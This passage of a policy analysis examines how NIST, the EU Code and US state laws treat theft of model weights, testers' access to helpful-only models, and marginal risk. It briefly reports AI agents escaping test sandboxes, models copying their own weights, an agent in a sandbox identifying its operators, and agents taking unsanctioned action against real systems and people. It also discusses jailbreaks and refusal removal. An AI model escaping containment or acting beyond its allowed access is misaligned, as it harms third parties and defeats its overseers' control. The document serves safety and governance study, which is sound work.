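WilmerHale's *NIST Issues New AI Risk Mitigation Guidelines and Software* (2024), a law firm's summary of the July 2024 draft, gives the third objective as "Manage the risks of model theft". By January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute had renamed it "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)". Besides stealing weights, unauthorised access includes taking any information that would substantially help someone recreate the model, and breaking in to use the model without copying it. The phrase "if necessary" allows for models that need no special protection.

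Under Practice 3.1, a developer assesses whether unauthorised access could create or significantly increase a risk of misuse, and if so estimates that risk. To help estimate the probability of theft, the institute suggests considering who might want the model and how skilled they are, how well the developer follows cybersecurity standards, and whether an employee might help an attacker. Where relevant, the developer can also hire testers to try to break in.

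The developer estimates the harm using the threat profiles and risk assessments it prepared before training the model. The institute does not tell the developer to use results from a helpful-only version for this estimate. But scores from the refusing model would only indicate what a thief could do with the refusals in place, and any serious thief would remove them.

The institute's cyber appendix describes a method that would suit weight theft. For rare and severe attacks, it suggests multiplying the impact by how much the model increases the likelihood, with both numbers based on several independent expert estimates or on studies of past attacks. This is the calculation in the middle row of the table. Expert estimates would be uncertain here because the event may never have happened.

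Practice 3.2 recommends ways to reduce the risk of theft. The developer should adapt its security to AI models, for example by blocking transfers of very large files, since model weights take up a lot of space. It should also guard against extraction attacks, in which someone reconstructs a model from its answers without access to the weights. It can limit who in the company has access to the weights or require two people to approve any use of them.

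The practice ends with an unusually firm recommendation that developers "only develop" a model that relies on confidentiality once they have "sufficiently mitigated" the risk of unauthorised access. If a developer learns that this risk has increased, it should adjust or halt further development until the risk is under control. The institute's advice on release is milder. A developer that can't manage the risk only has to determine whether to modify or delay the deployment. The firmer rule makes sense for theft, because a thief can take a model that the developer has never released.

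A developer can't apply this rule without knowing whether its model relies on confidentiality. The hypothetical model does, because $101 million of expected harm is far above the $5 million limit. If a stolen copy would add only $2 million, the developer could tolerate the risk even if theft were certain. Developers can only distinguish these cases by testing the model without safeguards, so the rule gives closed developers a good reason to run that test, although the institute never says so.

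The institute doesn't define "sufficiently". In their comments on the July 2024 draft, Schuett and colleagues noted that the same practice used the term "risk threshold" for the risk of theft. They thought this risk could be treated as a risk factor, meaning something that contributes to harm but isn't the harm itself. A fixed limit on the chance of theft would require the same security for a weak model as for a dangerous one, while a limit on the resulting harm would require more security for more dangerous models.

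The release decision may also leave out the risk of theft. When developers assess residual risk before release, the institute asks them to consider planned deployments and the access each one gives, and theft is not a planned deployment. A developer could therefore estimate the risk from theft under Objective 3 and the risk from customers under Objective 5, find each acceptable by itself, and never add them together. In the example with a $2 million limit, the $1 million from customers and the $2 million from theft would each pass, but the $3 million total would not.

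The list of mitigations in Appendix B partly closes this gap. The institute says it may be appropriate to change the development plan or delay development if other safeguards can't protect a model from misuse, "including considering the risk of unauthorized access". It also expects cloud companies to protect the weights they hold for their customers, so a developer that rents its computers has to estimate how well its cloud provider would resist a break-in.

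### Thieves in the biological appendix

In its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute lists several limitations of filtering dangerous material out of training data. One is that an attacker who obtains the weights can fine-tune the model on the excluded data. The institute therefore recognises that theft can weaken even one of the most durable safeguards. A developer that relies on filtering should measure how much ability the model regains when a tester gives it the excluded material.

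On the same page, the institute says developers may not need the highest security for weights unless their threat assessment identifies "sophisticated high-resource actors". It thinks basic restrictions on the service and checks on users can manage many chemical and biological risks, because they keep out unsophisticated people.

The two passages are consistent if the developer estimates the likelihood of theft instead of assuming it will happen. Stolen weights would be dangerous, but the people most likely to misuse the model may be unable to steal them. The appendix also gives a reason to worry less about states that could steal the weights. They often have expert scientists and specialised facilities already, and the institute notes that a model adds less risk when an attacker could probably succeed without it.

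But the person who steals the weights may not be the person who misuses them. A skilled group could sell the weights or post them online, and a novice who could never have broken into a data centre could then download them. A threat assessment that covers only whether novices can steal the weights would miss this route. It should also cover what the likely thieves would do with the weights, but the appendix gives no advice on that.

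### The EU Code's security commitment

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Recital 114 applies this requirement whether the provider offers the model by itself or inside a product. Recital 115 adds that cybersecurity should "duly consider" accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft and the circumvention of safety measures. It suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and data sets in ways that fit the circumstances and the risks.

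Ignoring theft would be hard to defend under this recital, which requires a provider to consider theft but not to assume it will happen. The recital also lists theft alongside the circumvention of safety measures, which is sensible because a thief usually needs to do both. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's cybersecurity provisions, including those in Article 55. The word "adequate" leaves unclear how strong an attacker a provider must keep out.

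The EU Code is more specific. Under Commitment 6, signatories agree to protect their models and physical infrastructure well enough that the systemic risks from theft and unauthorised release or access are acceptable. The commitment lasts until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and it exempts some weaker models. Like NIST's rule on confidentiality, it applies during development as well as after release.

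Each signatory sets a Security Goal naming the attackers it intends to keep out. Samwald and colleagues specify two groups that every goal must include:

- **Non-state external threats** are the ten professionals with up to EUR 1 million, who also have several months and major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.
- **Insider threats** include disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies who have got themselves hired, and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company. The term also covers accidental leaks.

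The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", given the model's current and expected abilities. The Code doesn't name states here. A provider of one of the world's most capable models would find it hard to argue that it expects no interest from foreign intelligence services, but the Code doesn't rule out that argument.

The Code then lists protections, and a signatory that departs from the list must achieve the same objectives another way. The signatory must keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights, and decrypt them for legitimate use only in memory that doesn't retain data. It must check at least every six months which people and programs have permission to access the weights. It also runs background checks, isolates models in sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach), and has testers attack its defences. It can introduce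 these protections in stages as the model becomes more capable.

These measures make theft less likely, and the Code's rules on assessment determine how much that likelihood should matter. The Code lists "vulnerability to model exfiltration", meaning theft or leakage of the weights, as a possible source of systemic risk, directly after the removal of guardrails. If a provider writes a scenario in which criminals steal the weights, the evaluators must treat those criminals as misuse actors and match them by fine-tuning the model or using an equivalent method.

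The comparison with the fully elicited model that signatories report to the AI Office covers *security* mitigations as well as safety ones. For a closed model, this is close to comparing the estimate in the table with one that assumes the weights are stolen. The AI Office would see roughly how much risk there would be if the security failed, but the signatory could still release the model because it expected the security to hold.

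The provider must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty about its security. Unlike NIST, which sets separate objectives, the Code links the risk of theft directly to the decision on whether the overall risk is acceptable, so a provider can't approve the two parts separately without considering the total.

### What the state laws say about securing weights

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have directly required developers to put in place reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access before training a covered model. Those protections would have had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled, well-funded groups that often work for states. These are stronger attackers than either of the two groups that the EU Code names.

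SB 53, which California enacted instead, requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of security. A developer must follow the practices it publishes, so a vague description is the easiest to comply with.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does give a reason to count theft in a risk assessment. It covers harm to which a developer's "storage" of a model materially contributes, as well as harm from its development, use or deployment, and theft is the most obvious way that storing a model could contribute to a catastrophe. However, the definition does not require developers to assume that their security will fail. The risk must be foreseeable and material, so a developer could leave theft out if it had good evidence that its security would hold.

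An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to describe protections that reduced the risk from "sophisticated actors". The amended act instead follows the approach of California's SB 53, under which developers publish a framework. Illinois requires large developers to cover cybersecurity in their frameworks, and its yearly audits could show whether a company has the controls it describes.

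The reporting rules differ more. Under SB 53, theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The EU Code requires a signatory to send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes theft of weights. California might therefore not learn of a theft until someone had used the weights to hurt people. A regulator would also need early reports to estimate the probability of theft from data instead of guessing.

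### How much is known about actual thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights to report, but this is weaker evidence of good security than it sounds. Suppose that ten developers had each held valuable weights for three years, and that each had a 2% chance of theft every year. The chance of no theft at all would be:

0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%

With a yearly chance of theft of 0.2%, the chance of seeing no thefts would be about 94%. A clean record is quite likely under both figures, so it doesn't help a developer choose between them. It does count against a yearly chance as high as 10%, which would leave only a 4% chance of no thefts. But some thefts might never become public, since a state that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep quiet. If half of all thefts stayed hidden, the chance of seeing none would rise to about 21%,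 and the evidence against the 10% figure would be much weaker.

AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers, so the reason no one has stolen a leading model may be that few capable groups have tried hard. Developers can't count on that continuing as models become more valuable.

The agents' escapes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments show that leading companies' containment can fail. The agents did not copy any model's weights, but the Code relies on sandboxes to stop models from copying themselves out. A developer that had assigned almost no probability to this kind of insider threat should raise its estimate.

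### Should a developer assume theft anyway?

One reason to assume theft is that its consequences would be severe. The developer could not recall the weights or keep its safeguards in place, and it might not know that it needed to warn anyone. If states can defeat the best commercial security, a low estimate of the chance of theft, such as 2%, may reflect little more than the developer's confidence in its own staff. The developer also has a commercial interest in a low estimate, since a high one could stop a profitable release.

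Schuett and colleagues object that risk estimates are too unreliable for deciding whether to release a model. Their objection is especially strong for stolen weights, because there are no known thefts to learn from.

One argument against assuming theft is that security is a mitigation like any other. A developer that encrypts its weights and limits access to ten people has made its model safer than one that leaves copies on office laptops, but an assessment that assumes theft would give both the same score. Assuming theft would also remove most of the incentive to spend money on security, since the spending could never improve the result. A closed model would get nearly the same result as an open-weight one, even though a thief who keeps the weights secret gives far fewer people access to them than a developer who publishes them.

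Requiring assessments to assume stolen weights would also cause almost every model with a serious dangerous ability to fail, however well its developer guarded it. This would in effect limit what abilities a model may have. Some people would welcome that limit, but lawmakers who want it should adopt it openly instead of hiding it in an assumption about theft.

These replies are strong enough to reject assumed theft as a general rule for release decisions, but developers still need to consider theft and test the model without safeguards. One way to rely less on a guessed probability of theft is to tie security requirements directly to the model's abilities. The EU Code does this by requiring signatories to describe the security they would need at each risk tier. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its unprotected model must then meet a higher security standard, whether it thinks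 the chance of theft is 2% or 0.2%.

A developer should still assume that some attackers would succeed. If its Security Goal covers criminals but not states, it has no basis for claiming that its security would stop a state. The relevant probability is then the chance that a state tries. Suppose the developer puts this at 30% a year, and keeps the earlier figures of $20 million of harm from a state's theft and a 0.5% chance of $340 million from criminals:

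$1 million + 30% × $20 million + 0.5% × $340 million = $8.7 million

The total is well below the $101 million that follows from assuming theft, but above the $5 million limit. The developer would have to strengthen its security against states or make the unprotected model less dangerous before going ahead.

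## Government testers' access to models without safeguards

A developer can test its own closed model without safeguards at any time because it holds the weights. A government that wants to check the result needs the developer to provide a suitable version. Since 2024, the US and UK institutes have received versions of some leading models with progressively weaker safeguards, under voluntary agreements with the developers. The European Commission can legally demand access to a model, but probably not before the model goes on the market.

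### Why testers ask for a helpful-only version

Outside testers usually have a new model for a limited time, so getting around refusals leaves them less time to measure what the model can do. UK AISI's expert needed more than seven hours to find a jailbreak for one well-defended model. Even a good jailbreak may fail on the next question or make the answers worse, so a low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the jailbreak worked badly. Testers can rule out the second explanation by using a helpful-only model, which follows harmful instructions without a jailbreak.

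Refusals are especially misleading in long tasks. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes as they were then called, tested OpenAI's o1, the US team let the model send up to 100 messages in each attempt at a hacking puzzle. Suppose that a model refuses 1% of the time at each message, and that one refusal ends the attempt. These figures are invented. The chance of getting through all 100 messages is then:

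0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Occasional refusals can reduce a model's success rate on a hard task from 5% of attempts to 1.8%. The US team gave each model ten attempts at a task, and one of its measures counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On that measure, the model's chance of solving the hard task falls from 40% to 17%. On an easy task that the model would otherwise complete in 60% of attempts, the chance falls only from nearly 100% to 92%. Refusals therefore distort results most on tasks the model can only just do, where testers most need to know whether it has gained a new skill.

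Testers can partly avoid the problem of refusals by asking about harmless subjects. US AISI tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory biology (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). A model has little reason to refuse these questions, but a high score on ordinary laboratory work is only indirect evidence that it could help with a weapon.

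Testers can also use a helpful-only version to measure how well safeguards work. They can compare a jailbroken model's answers with those it would give without safeguards, as in the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives precise scoring of harmful answers as one benefit of providing such versions. Another is that testers can develop an attack on an unprotected model first, then refine it against increasingly strong defences.

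### Degrees of access

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, asked companies about the highest level of access they had given outside evaluators before a release (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). Its scale rises from the normal service to a service with the filters disabled, then a helpful-only or base model, then fine-tuning without safety checks. Having the weights gives a tester more freedom than any of these.

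| Access | What the tester can measure | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | What an ordinary customer can get | Ability behind the filters and refusals |
| Filters off | How well refusal training works by itself | Ability behind the refusals |
| Helpful-only version | What the model can do as trained | Ability that an attacker could add |
| Fine-tuning rights | How much hostile fine-tuning adds | The effect of attacks that need the weights, such as refusal ablation |
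| The weights | Nearly everything a thief could do | Whatever the tester lacks the time, money or data to try |

The Future of Life Institute treats helpful-only and base models as equivalent, but testing them can give different results. A base model has had only pre-training, so it hasn't learned to follow instructions and may do badly on a task it has the knowledge to complete. A tester who receives a base model has no refusals to get around but may still underestimate the danger.

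Developers can also help testers find holes in the safeguards without giving them a less protected model. For example, they can explain how a filter works, show the score it gives each request, or stop banning the testers' accounts. None of this shows testers what the model could do for somebody who had the weights.

### What governments have received

The UK AI Security Institute says that by February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release, and that in April it agreed with its US counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. The table lists the main cases in which the developer, the institutes or the press has described the version tested. Developers gave all of this access voluntarily.

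| When | Model | Testers | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Both institutes | Pre-release version |
| Late 2024 | o1 | Both institutes | Early version without all the safeguards of the public one |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Both institutes | A range from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded |
| May to August 2025 | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | UK AISI | Helpful-only variants and prototype safeguards, with some protections off |
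| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Early access, then the released product |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Pre-release version with cyber filters off |

US AISI and UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking and software development, and also tested its safeguards. They describe the model they tested as a pre-deployment version, but that description doesn't show how often it refused requests. They warn that users would probably find better ways to improve the model's performance and bypass its safeguards than the testers found in their limited time.

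The o1 tests covered the same subjects except safeguards. A version that lacks some of the public release's protections is not necessarily helpful-only, since it could lack filters but still have refusal training. The early version also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. US AISI and UK AISI adjusted their software to compensate, but they note that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher. Early access can therefore mislead testers for reasons unrelated to refusals. On 40 public hacking puzzles, o1 solved 45% within ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the older models, and the finished model might have solved more.

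By 2025 government testers had much deeper access. Anthropic gave both institutes versions of its models at every level of protection, along with early versions of its filters, the filters' scores, and details of the requests it prohibits. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes OpenAI's helpful-only variants as having "certain guardrails removed", which may mean that others remained. OpenAI also let UK AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and turned off account bans during the tests.

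OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have these advantages. Late in the testing, finding an attack that got past every layer took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have led to a ban. The results with bans turned off are therefore a poor estimate of what a customer could do. The helpful-only variants are a more relevant test of what someone who stole the weights could do, because a thief has no account to ban.

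UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute in-depth access, including tools and safeguard details that were not public. Neither company lists the weights or the right to fine-tune among what it provided. This fits UK AISI's earlier statement that it often has no way to fine-tune the closed models it tests. The developers of these models remain largely responsible for measuring what hostile fine-tuning could add.

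The UK AI Security Institute has since announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, in December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft, in May 2026, that covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models had. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) adds that the institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters off, and that the attacks occurred in 29.2% of runs. Switching off the filters left any refusal training in place, as in the July comparison with Kimi K3.

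### What the EU Code offers outside evaluators

Under the EU Code, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test its model before release. Samwald and colleagues give these evaluators the same right to adequate access as the internal team, including, as appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. They consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. Evaluators may also need to see the numbers inside the model as it runs, because they can learn more from these than from its answers.

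A signatory can skip outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It also has to justify the omission to the AI Office.

Government institutes could probably serve as these evaluators. The main conditions are expertise, good security and independence from the developer, and UK AISI seems to meet them. But the signatory chooses whom to appoint, so no institute has a right to access the model.

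After release, the signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest mitigations. Samwald and colleagues again make an exception for models that are similarly safe to an earlier one. The signatory can provide access online, on its premises or on its own hardware. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators and can't retaliate against those who follow the rules. It also can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would increase the risk.

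### The Commission's power under Article 92

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission the power to evaluate general-purpose models. It can do this to check whether a provider is complying with the Act, when the information it has requested isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an online interface or other suitable technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access can face the same fines as for other breaches.

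The article doesn't mention helpful-only versions or weights. The Commission could argue that a model that refuses every question about pathogens is unsuitable for investigating biological risk, and that argument seems strong. It is less clear whether the Commission could make a provider create a helpful-only version if none existed. Access to the weights would solve this problem, because the Commission's experts could then remove the refusals.

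Timing is a greater obstacle, because the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. The Commission could cite the Act's rules on early notification and evaluation before release to argue for earlier access, but nothing in the Act requires a provider to delay release until the Commission has tested its model.

The Code doesn't create such a waiting period either. It requires a signatory to send its full report by the time it releases the model, and allows up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report. The AI Office might therefore not see the results of tests without safeguards until the day of release or later.

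### What NIST suggests

In Practice 6.4 of NIST's January 2025 draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers consider giving vetted outside researchers "access to models with fewer safeguards" so that they can attack the model after deployment. It also says developers should promise not to sue or restrict the accounts of researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws.

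The records suggested under the same practice include a description of the process for giving vetted researchers this access. A developer that keeps this record needs to have such a process, although the recommendation is only to consider having one. "Fewer safeguards" could mean anything from a model missing one filter to a helpful-only model.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests giving pre-release red-teamers extra access to make up for having less time or money than a real attacker. That difference would be a good reason to give them a helpful-only version of the model. But the guidance is voluntary and gives government agencies no right to receive a model.

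### Whether any government can compel access before release

No government covered here has a clear power to obtain a helpful-only version of a closed model before release. The US and UK institutes depend on agreements for this access. Before it was revoked, Executive Order 14110 entitled the US government to some test results but not to the models. The US state laws and China's assessment of public services don't give officials a helpful-only version either.

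The EU comes closest to requiring that government testers get access to models without safeguards. Signatories to its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise to arrange outside testing before release, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access requested under Article 92 of the AI Act. However, the promise covers only companies that signed the code and lets them choose the tester, and the Commission's power is likely to be useful only after release.

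Once a developer publishes a model's weights, government testers can download the model and remove its refusals without the developer's permission. But the developer can't take the model back by then, so testing access before release matters more for a planned open-weight model than for a closed one.

### Secrecy and dependence on the developer

US AISI and UK AISI published both 2024 reports after the models were released, 28 days after for Claude and 13 days after for o1. The companies saw initial findings before release, so the tests could have influenced their decisions, but the public couldn't know whether they had. The institutes say in both reports that their findings are not a judgement on whether the model is safe to release.

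UK AISI withheld its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This can be justified, because a detailed account of what a model knows about pathogens could help somebody misuse it. But outsiders then have to trust that the institute and the company dealt properly with anything serious. OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests in its safety document for o1 but left out the results.

Much of what is known about this access comes from the companies. The September 2025 statements from UK AISI and NIST refer readers to posts by Anthropic and OpenAI for details. A company could overstate its cooperation and omit a request it had refused. Publishing the version tested, the length of access and any refused requests would let readers judge how thorough a test was and reveal little to an attacker.

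Voluntary access also lets the developer decide which version to provide and for how long. In August 2026, after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pause was sensible, but a company could stop cooperating for worse reasons. An institute that hopes to test the next model may hesitate to publish harsh findings about the current one, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had held back.

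Cooperation has advantages that a legal order can't easily reproduce. OpenAI met UK AISI about once a week and built special configurations for its tests, and Anthropic was in daily contact with the institutes during critical periods. A company that handed over a model only because the law required it might explain very little about how it worked. A power to compel access would probably be most useful as a fallback for dealing with developers that refuse to cooperate or that provide a version too well protected to test.

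### The danger of running unprotected models

A helpful-only version is attractive to thieves because somebody has already done the work of removing the refusals. In the earlier invented example, a stolen copy would cause $100 million of expected harm a year, and the chance of theft from the developer was 2% a year. Suppose a government laboratory receives its own copy, faces the same yearly chance of theft and deletes the copy after 20 of the year's 260 working days. The additional expected harm over the following year is:

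$100 million × 2% × (20 / 260) ≈ $150,000

That is small compared with the $3 million the developer had already estimated. Keeping the copy at the laboratory all year would add about $2 million. Security conditions and a firm deletion date therefore matter more than whether testers receive the unprotected version.

Online access avoids making an extra copy of the weights, but the developer may see the testers' questions, which could contain sensitive knowledge about weapons. Samwald and colleagues partly address this by forbidding signatories to store or analyse outside evaluators' questions and answers without permission. They also require security measures for the access itself. If testers run the model on government computers, they can keep their questions private, but the developer has to trust the government's security.

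A model without safeguards can also cause harm during the test. When testers ask an agent (a model that can use software tools) to attack a simulated network, they depend on the sandbox to keep it away from real networks. In an experiment the UK AI Security Institute described in April 2026, an agent inside one of its sandboxes learned the institute's name and the identity of one of the human operators, despite initial countermeasures.

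A more serious failure followed in July, when AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute disclosed the incident and changed how it secures its evaluations. On 1 October it published an update on those changes and the remaining work.

The danger depends partly on the kind of test. A helpful-only model can answer biology questions on a computer with no outside connection, where the main risks are that somebody steals the model or misuses its answers. Cyber tests are harder to contain because the agent needs tools and a network to attack, so testers have more reason to fix their sandboxes before they switch off a model's safeguards.

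## Marginal risk: comparison with models already available

A test may show that a model is dangerous once its refusals are gone. But an attacker may already be able to download another model that is just as capable, in which case publishing the new one adds little. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it doesn't

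The second term covers what attackers can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models.

### How the comparison changes a test result

The invented model from the earlier examples completed 4% of hazardous biology tasks as shipped and 55% with its refusals removed, which is above the limit of 50%. If the limit were the only test, the developer would keep the weights private. But suppose the best existing open-weight model scores 54% with its refusals removed. An attacker would gain only one percentage point from the new model, so the developer could reasonably argue for publishing it.

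If the existing model scores only 20% without refusals, the argument fails. But a developer can hide this by testing the two models under the wrong conditions. Suppose the existing model scores 3% as shipped:

| New model | Existing open-weight model | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|
| As shipped, 4% | As shipped, 3% | 1 point higher |
| As shipped, 4% | Refusals removed, 20% | 16 points lower |
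| Refusals removed, 55% | As shipped, 3% | 52 points higher |
| Refusals removed, 55% | Refusals removed, 20% | 35 points higher |

Only the last row describes an attacker's real choice, since a person who would remove the refusals from one model would remove them from the other. A marginal risk assessment therefore needs to test both models with their safeguards removed. An existing closed model is harder to compare. Unless someone has stolen its weights, the assessment should count only what attackers can get from it through jailbreaks.

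### NTIA's advice to monitor open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, applied this idea to published weights. Executive Order 14110 had called for the study, and 332 people and organisations sent comments. The definition is in NTIA's *Background*, the chapter on method. A risk from open weights counts as marginal if it meets three conditions:

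1. It is greater than the risk from comparable closed models.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models too small or limited to count as dual-use foundation models.
3. It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already released.

The third condition matters most when deciding whether to restrict weights, because nobody can withdraw models that people already have. But NTIA warns that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

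NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models after release, so the evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive too late to be useful. Before release, testing a model with its safeguards removed would supply some of that evidence in time. NTIA's full report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), recommends criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their weights become widely available.

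NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* therefore advised the government not to restrict them "at this time" but to monitor the risks and keep the option open. The government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and consider acting once marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. A model could therefore add some risk and still be acceptable if it also brought large benefits.

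NTIA wanted the government to track, among other things, the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Restrictions work best during that period because it may be impossible to remove an ability from circulation once an open-weight model has it.

### NIST's rule on existing tools

NIST published its first draft guidance on misuse four days before NTIA's report. Jung (2024), writing for a technology policy think tank in *Comments of TechFreedom*, complained that the two documents were inconsistent. He acknowledged that NIST told developers to compare a new model with existing ones, which he called "quasi-marginal-risk-analysis", but objected that it ignored the benefits of openness. He wanted separate guidance for open and closed models.

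NIST listed a stronger emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes in its January 2025 draft. The draft covers only the "additional or novel" misuse risk a model introduces. Under Practice 1.3, the U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to measure a new model's risk against the tools attackers already have, including existing models. Jung's objection about benefits still partly applies. NIST mentions that expected benefits can change an organisation's risk tolerance but, unlike NTIA, does not weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits.

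The instruction to use a baseline is firmer than the advice on removing safeguards. Developers should "account for" existing tools, but need only "consider" testing a model without safeguards. A developer could therefore include the dangerous models already in circulation in its baseline while testing its own model with refusals intact, as in the second row of the table. This would be a poor reading of Practice 1.3, because the baseline consists of what attackers can use, including altered copies of existing models. The new model's score should therefore include what attackers could get by altering it.

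The institute also asks developers to consider whether a new model would make harmful activity cheaper or easier to scale up. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in this respect. Developers should update their estimates when the wider supply of tools changes, so the baseline changes over time.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

The EU Code lets signatories do less testing and reporting for a model that resembles an earlier one. If the new model is "similarly safe or safer", its provider doesn't have to appoint outside evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards or publish a summary of its report. The provider still has to do its own evaluation of the model.

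The provider first needs a "safe reference model" for the risk in question. Samwald and colleagues set these conditions for it:

- It went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
- The provider knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models.
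- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The provider then compares the new model with the reference model, and must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model's scores on quick benchmarks must be no higher, apart from negligible error and minor increases that add no material risk. There must also be no known difference, including in safeguards, that would foreseeably make the risk materially greater. The provider must allow a wide enough safety margin for what it doesn't know about the reference model.

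This differs from marginal risk. If a dangerous open-weight model is already available, the marginal risk of a second one may be small, but the first can't serve as a *safe* reference. The provider can still consider the first model elsewhere in its assessment, since the Code suggests studying the abilities of other models on the market.

A closed model is also rarely a suitable reference for an open-weight one. Even if the two models have the same abilities, downloading the weights and training away the refusals is materially different from trying jailbreaks as a customer.

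### Whether the reference model needs a removal test

The Code's elicitation requirements applied to any reference model that qualified by completing the full assessment, so the case for testing such a model without refusals is as strong as for any other model under the Code.

The rule for older models is much looser. A model on the market before July 2025 can qualify without any assessment under the Code. Meta's largest Llama-3 model is old enough, and anybody can inspect its weights, yet Dombrowski and colleagues easily removed most of its refusals. Such a result might give a provider reasonable grounds to doubt the model's safety, particularly if the altered copy also did well on harder tasks. But the Code doesn't expressly require the provider to test an older model this way before relying on it.

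A provider could also go wrong by comparing scores only for the models as shipped. Two of the invented models from the earlier examples both scored 4% as shipped but were 43 points apart without refusals, so the provider might treat the more dangerous one as about as safe as the other.

The Code provides a good argument against this shortcut. It requires the benchmarks to follow the same measure as the main evaluations, and there is a strong case for removing an open-weight model's refusals in those evaluations. The glossary says that comparisons are between single versions of each model, but it doesn't specify which versions. The best reading is that a provider should compare both models without refusals, although a provider with an older reference model could dispute this.

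### The exemption from security duties

The Code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model with public weights. The reasoning is that nobody needs to steal a model if they can download a better one. This exemption is a purer test of marginal risk than the "similarly safe" rule, because it doesn't require the public model to be safe.

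The exemption doesn't mention refusals. Since a thief would remove them, the provider should compare both models without them. Samwald and colleagues also don't specify which capabilities count. A closed model might be worse than a public one at coding and general knowledge but still be worth stealing because its developer trained it on private laboratory data that made it better at virology. A careful provider would claim the exemption only if its model was weaker in every dangerous field.

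### How fast the baseline moves

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. To measure it, the institute looked for the earlier closed model whose results were closest:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap in release dates |
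|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network attack | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The four-to-seven-month range is for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also cautions that the figures cover only cyber abilities and don't predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that were unusually large advances in April 2026. Its earlier trends report had put the general gap at four to eight months, using outside data.

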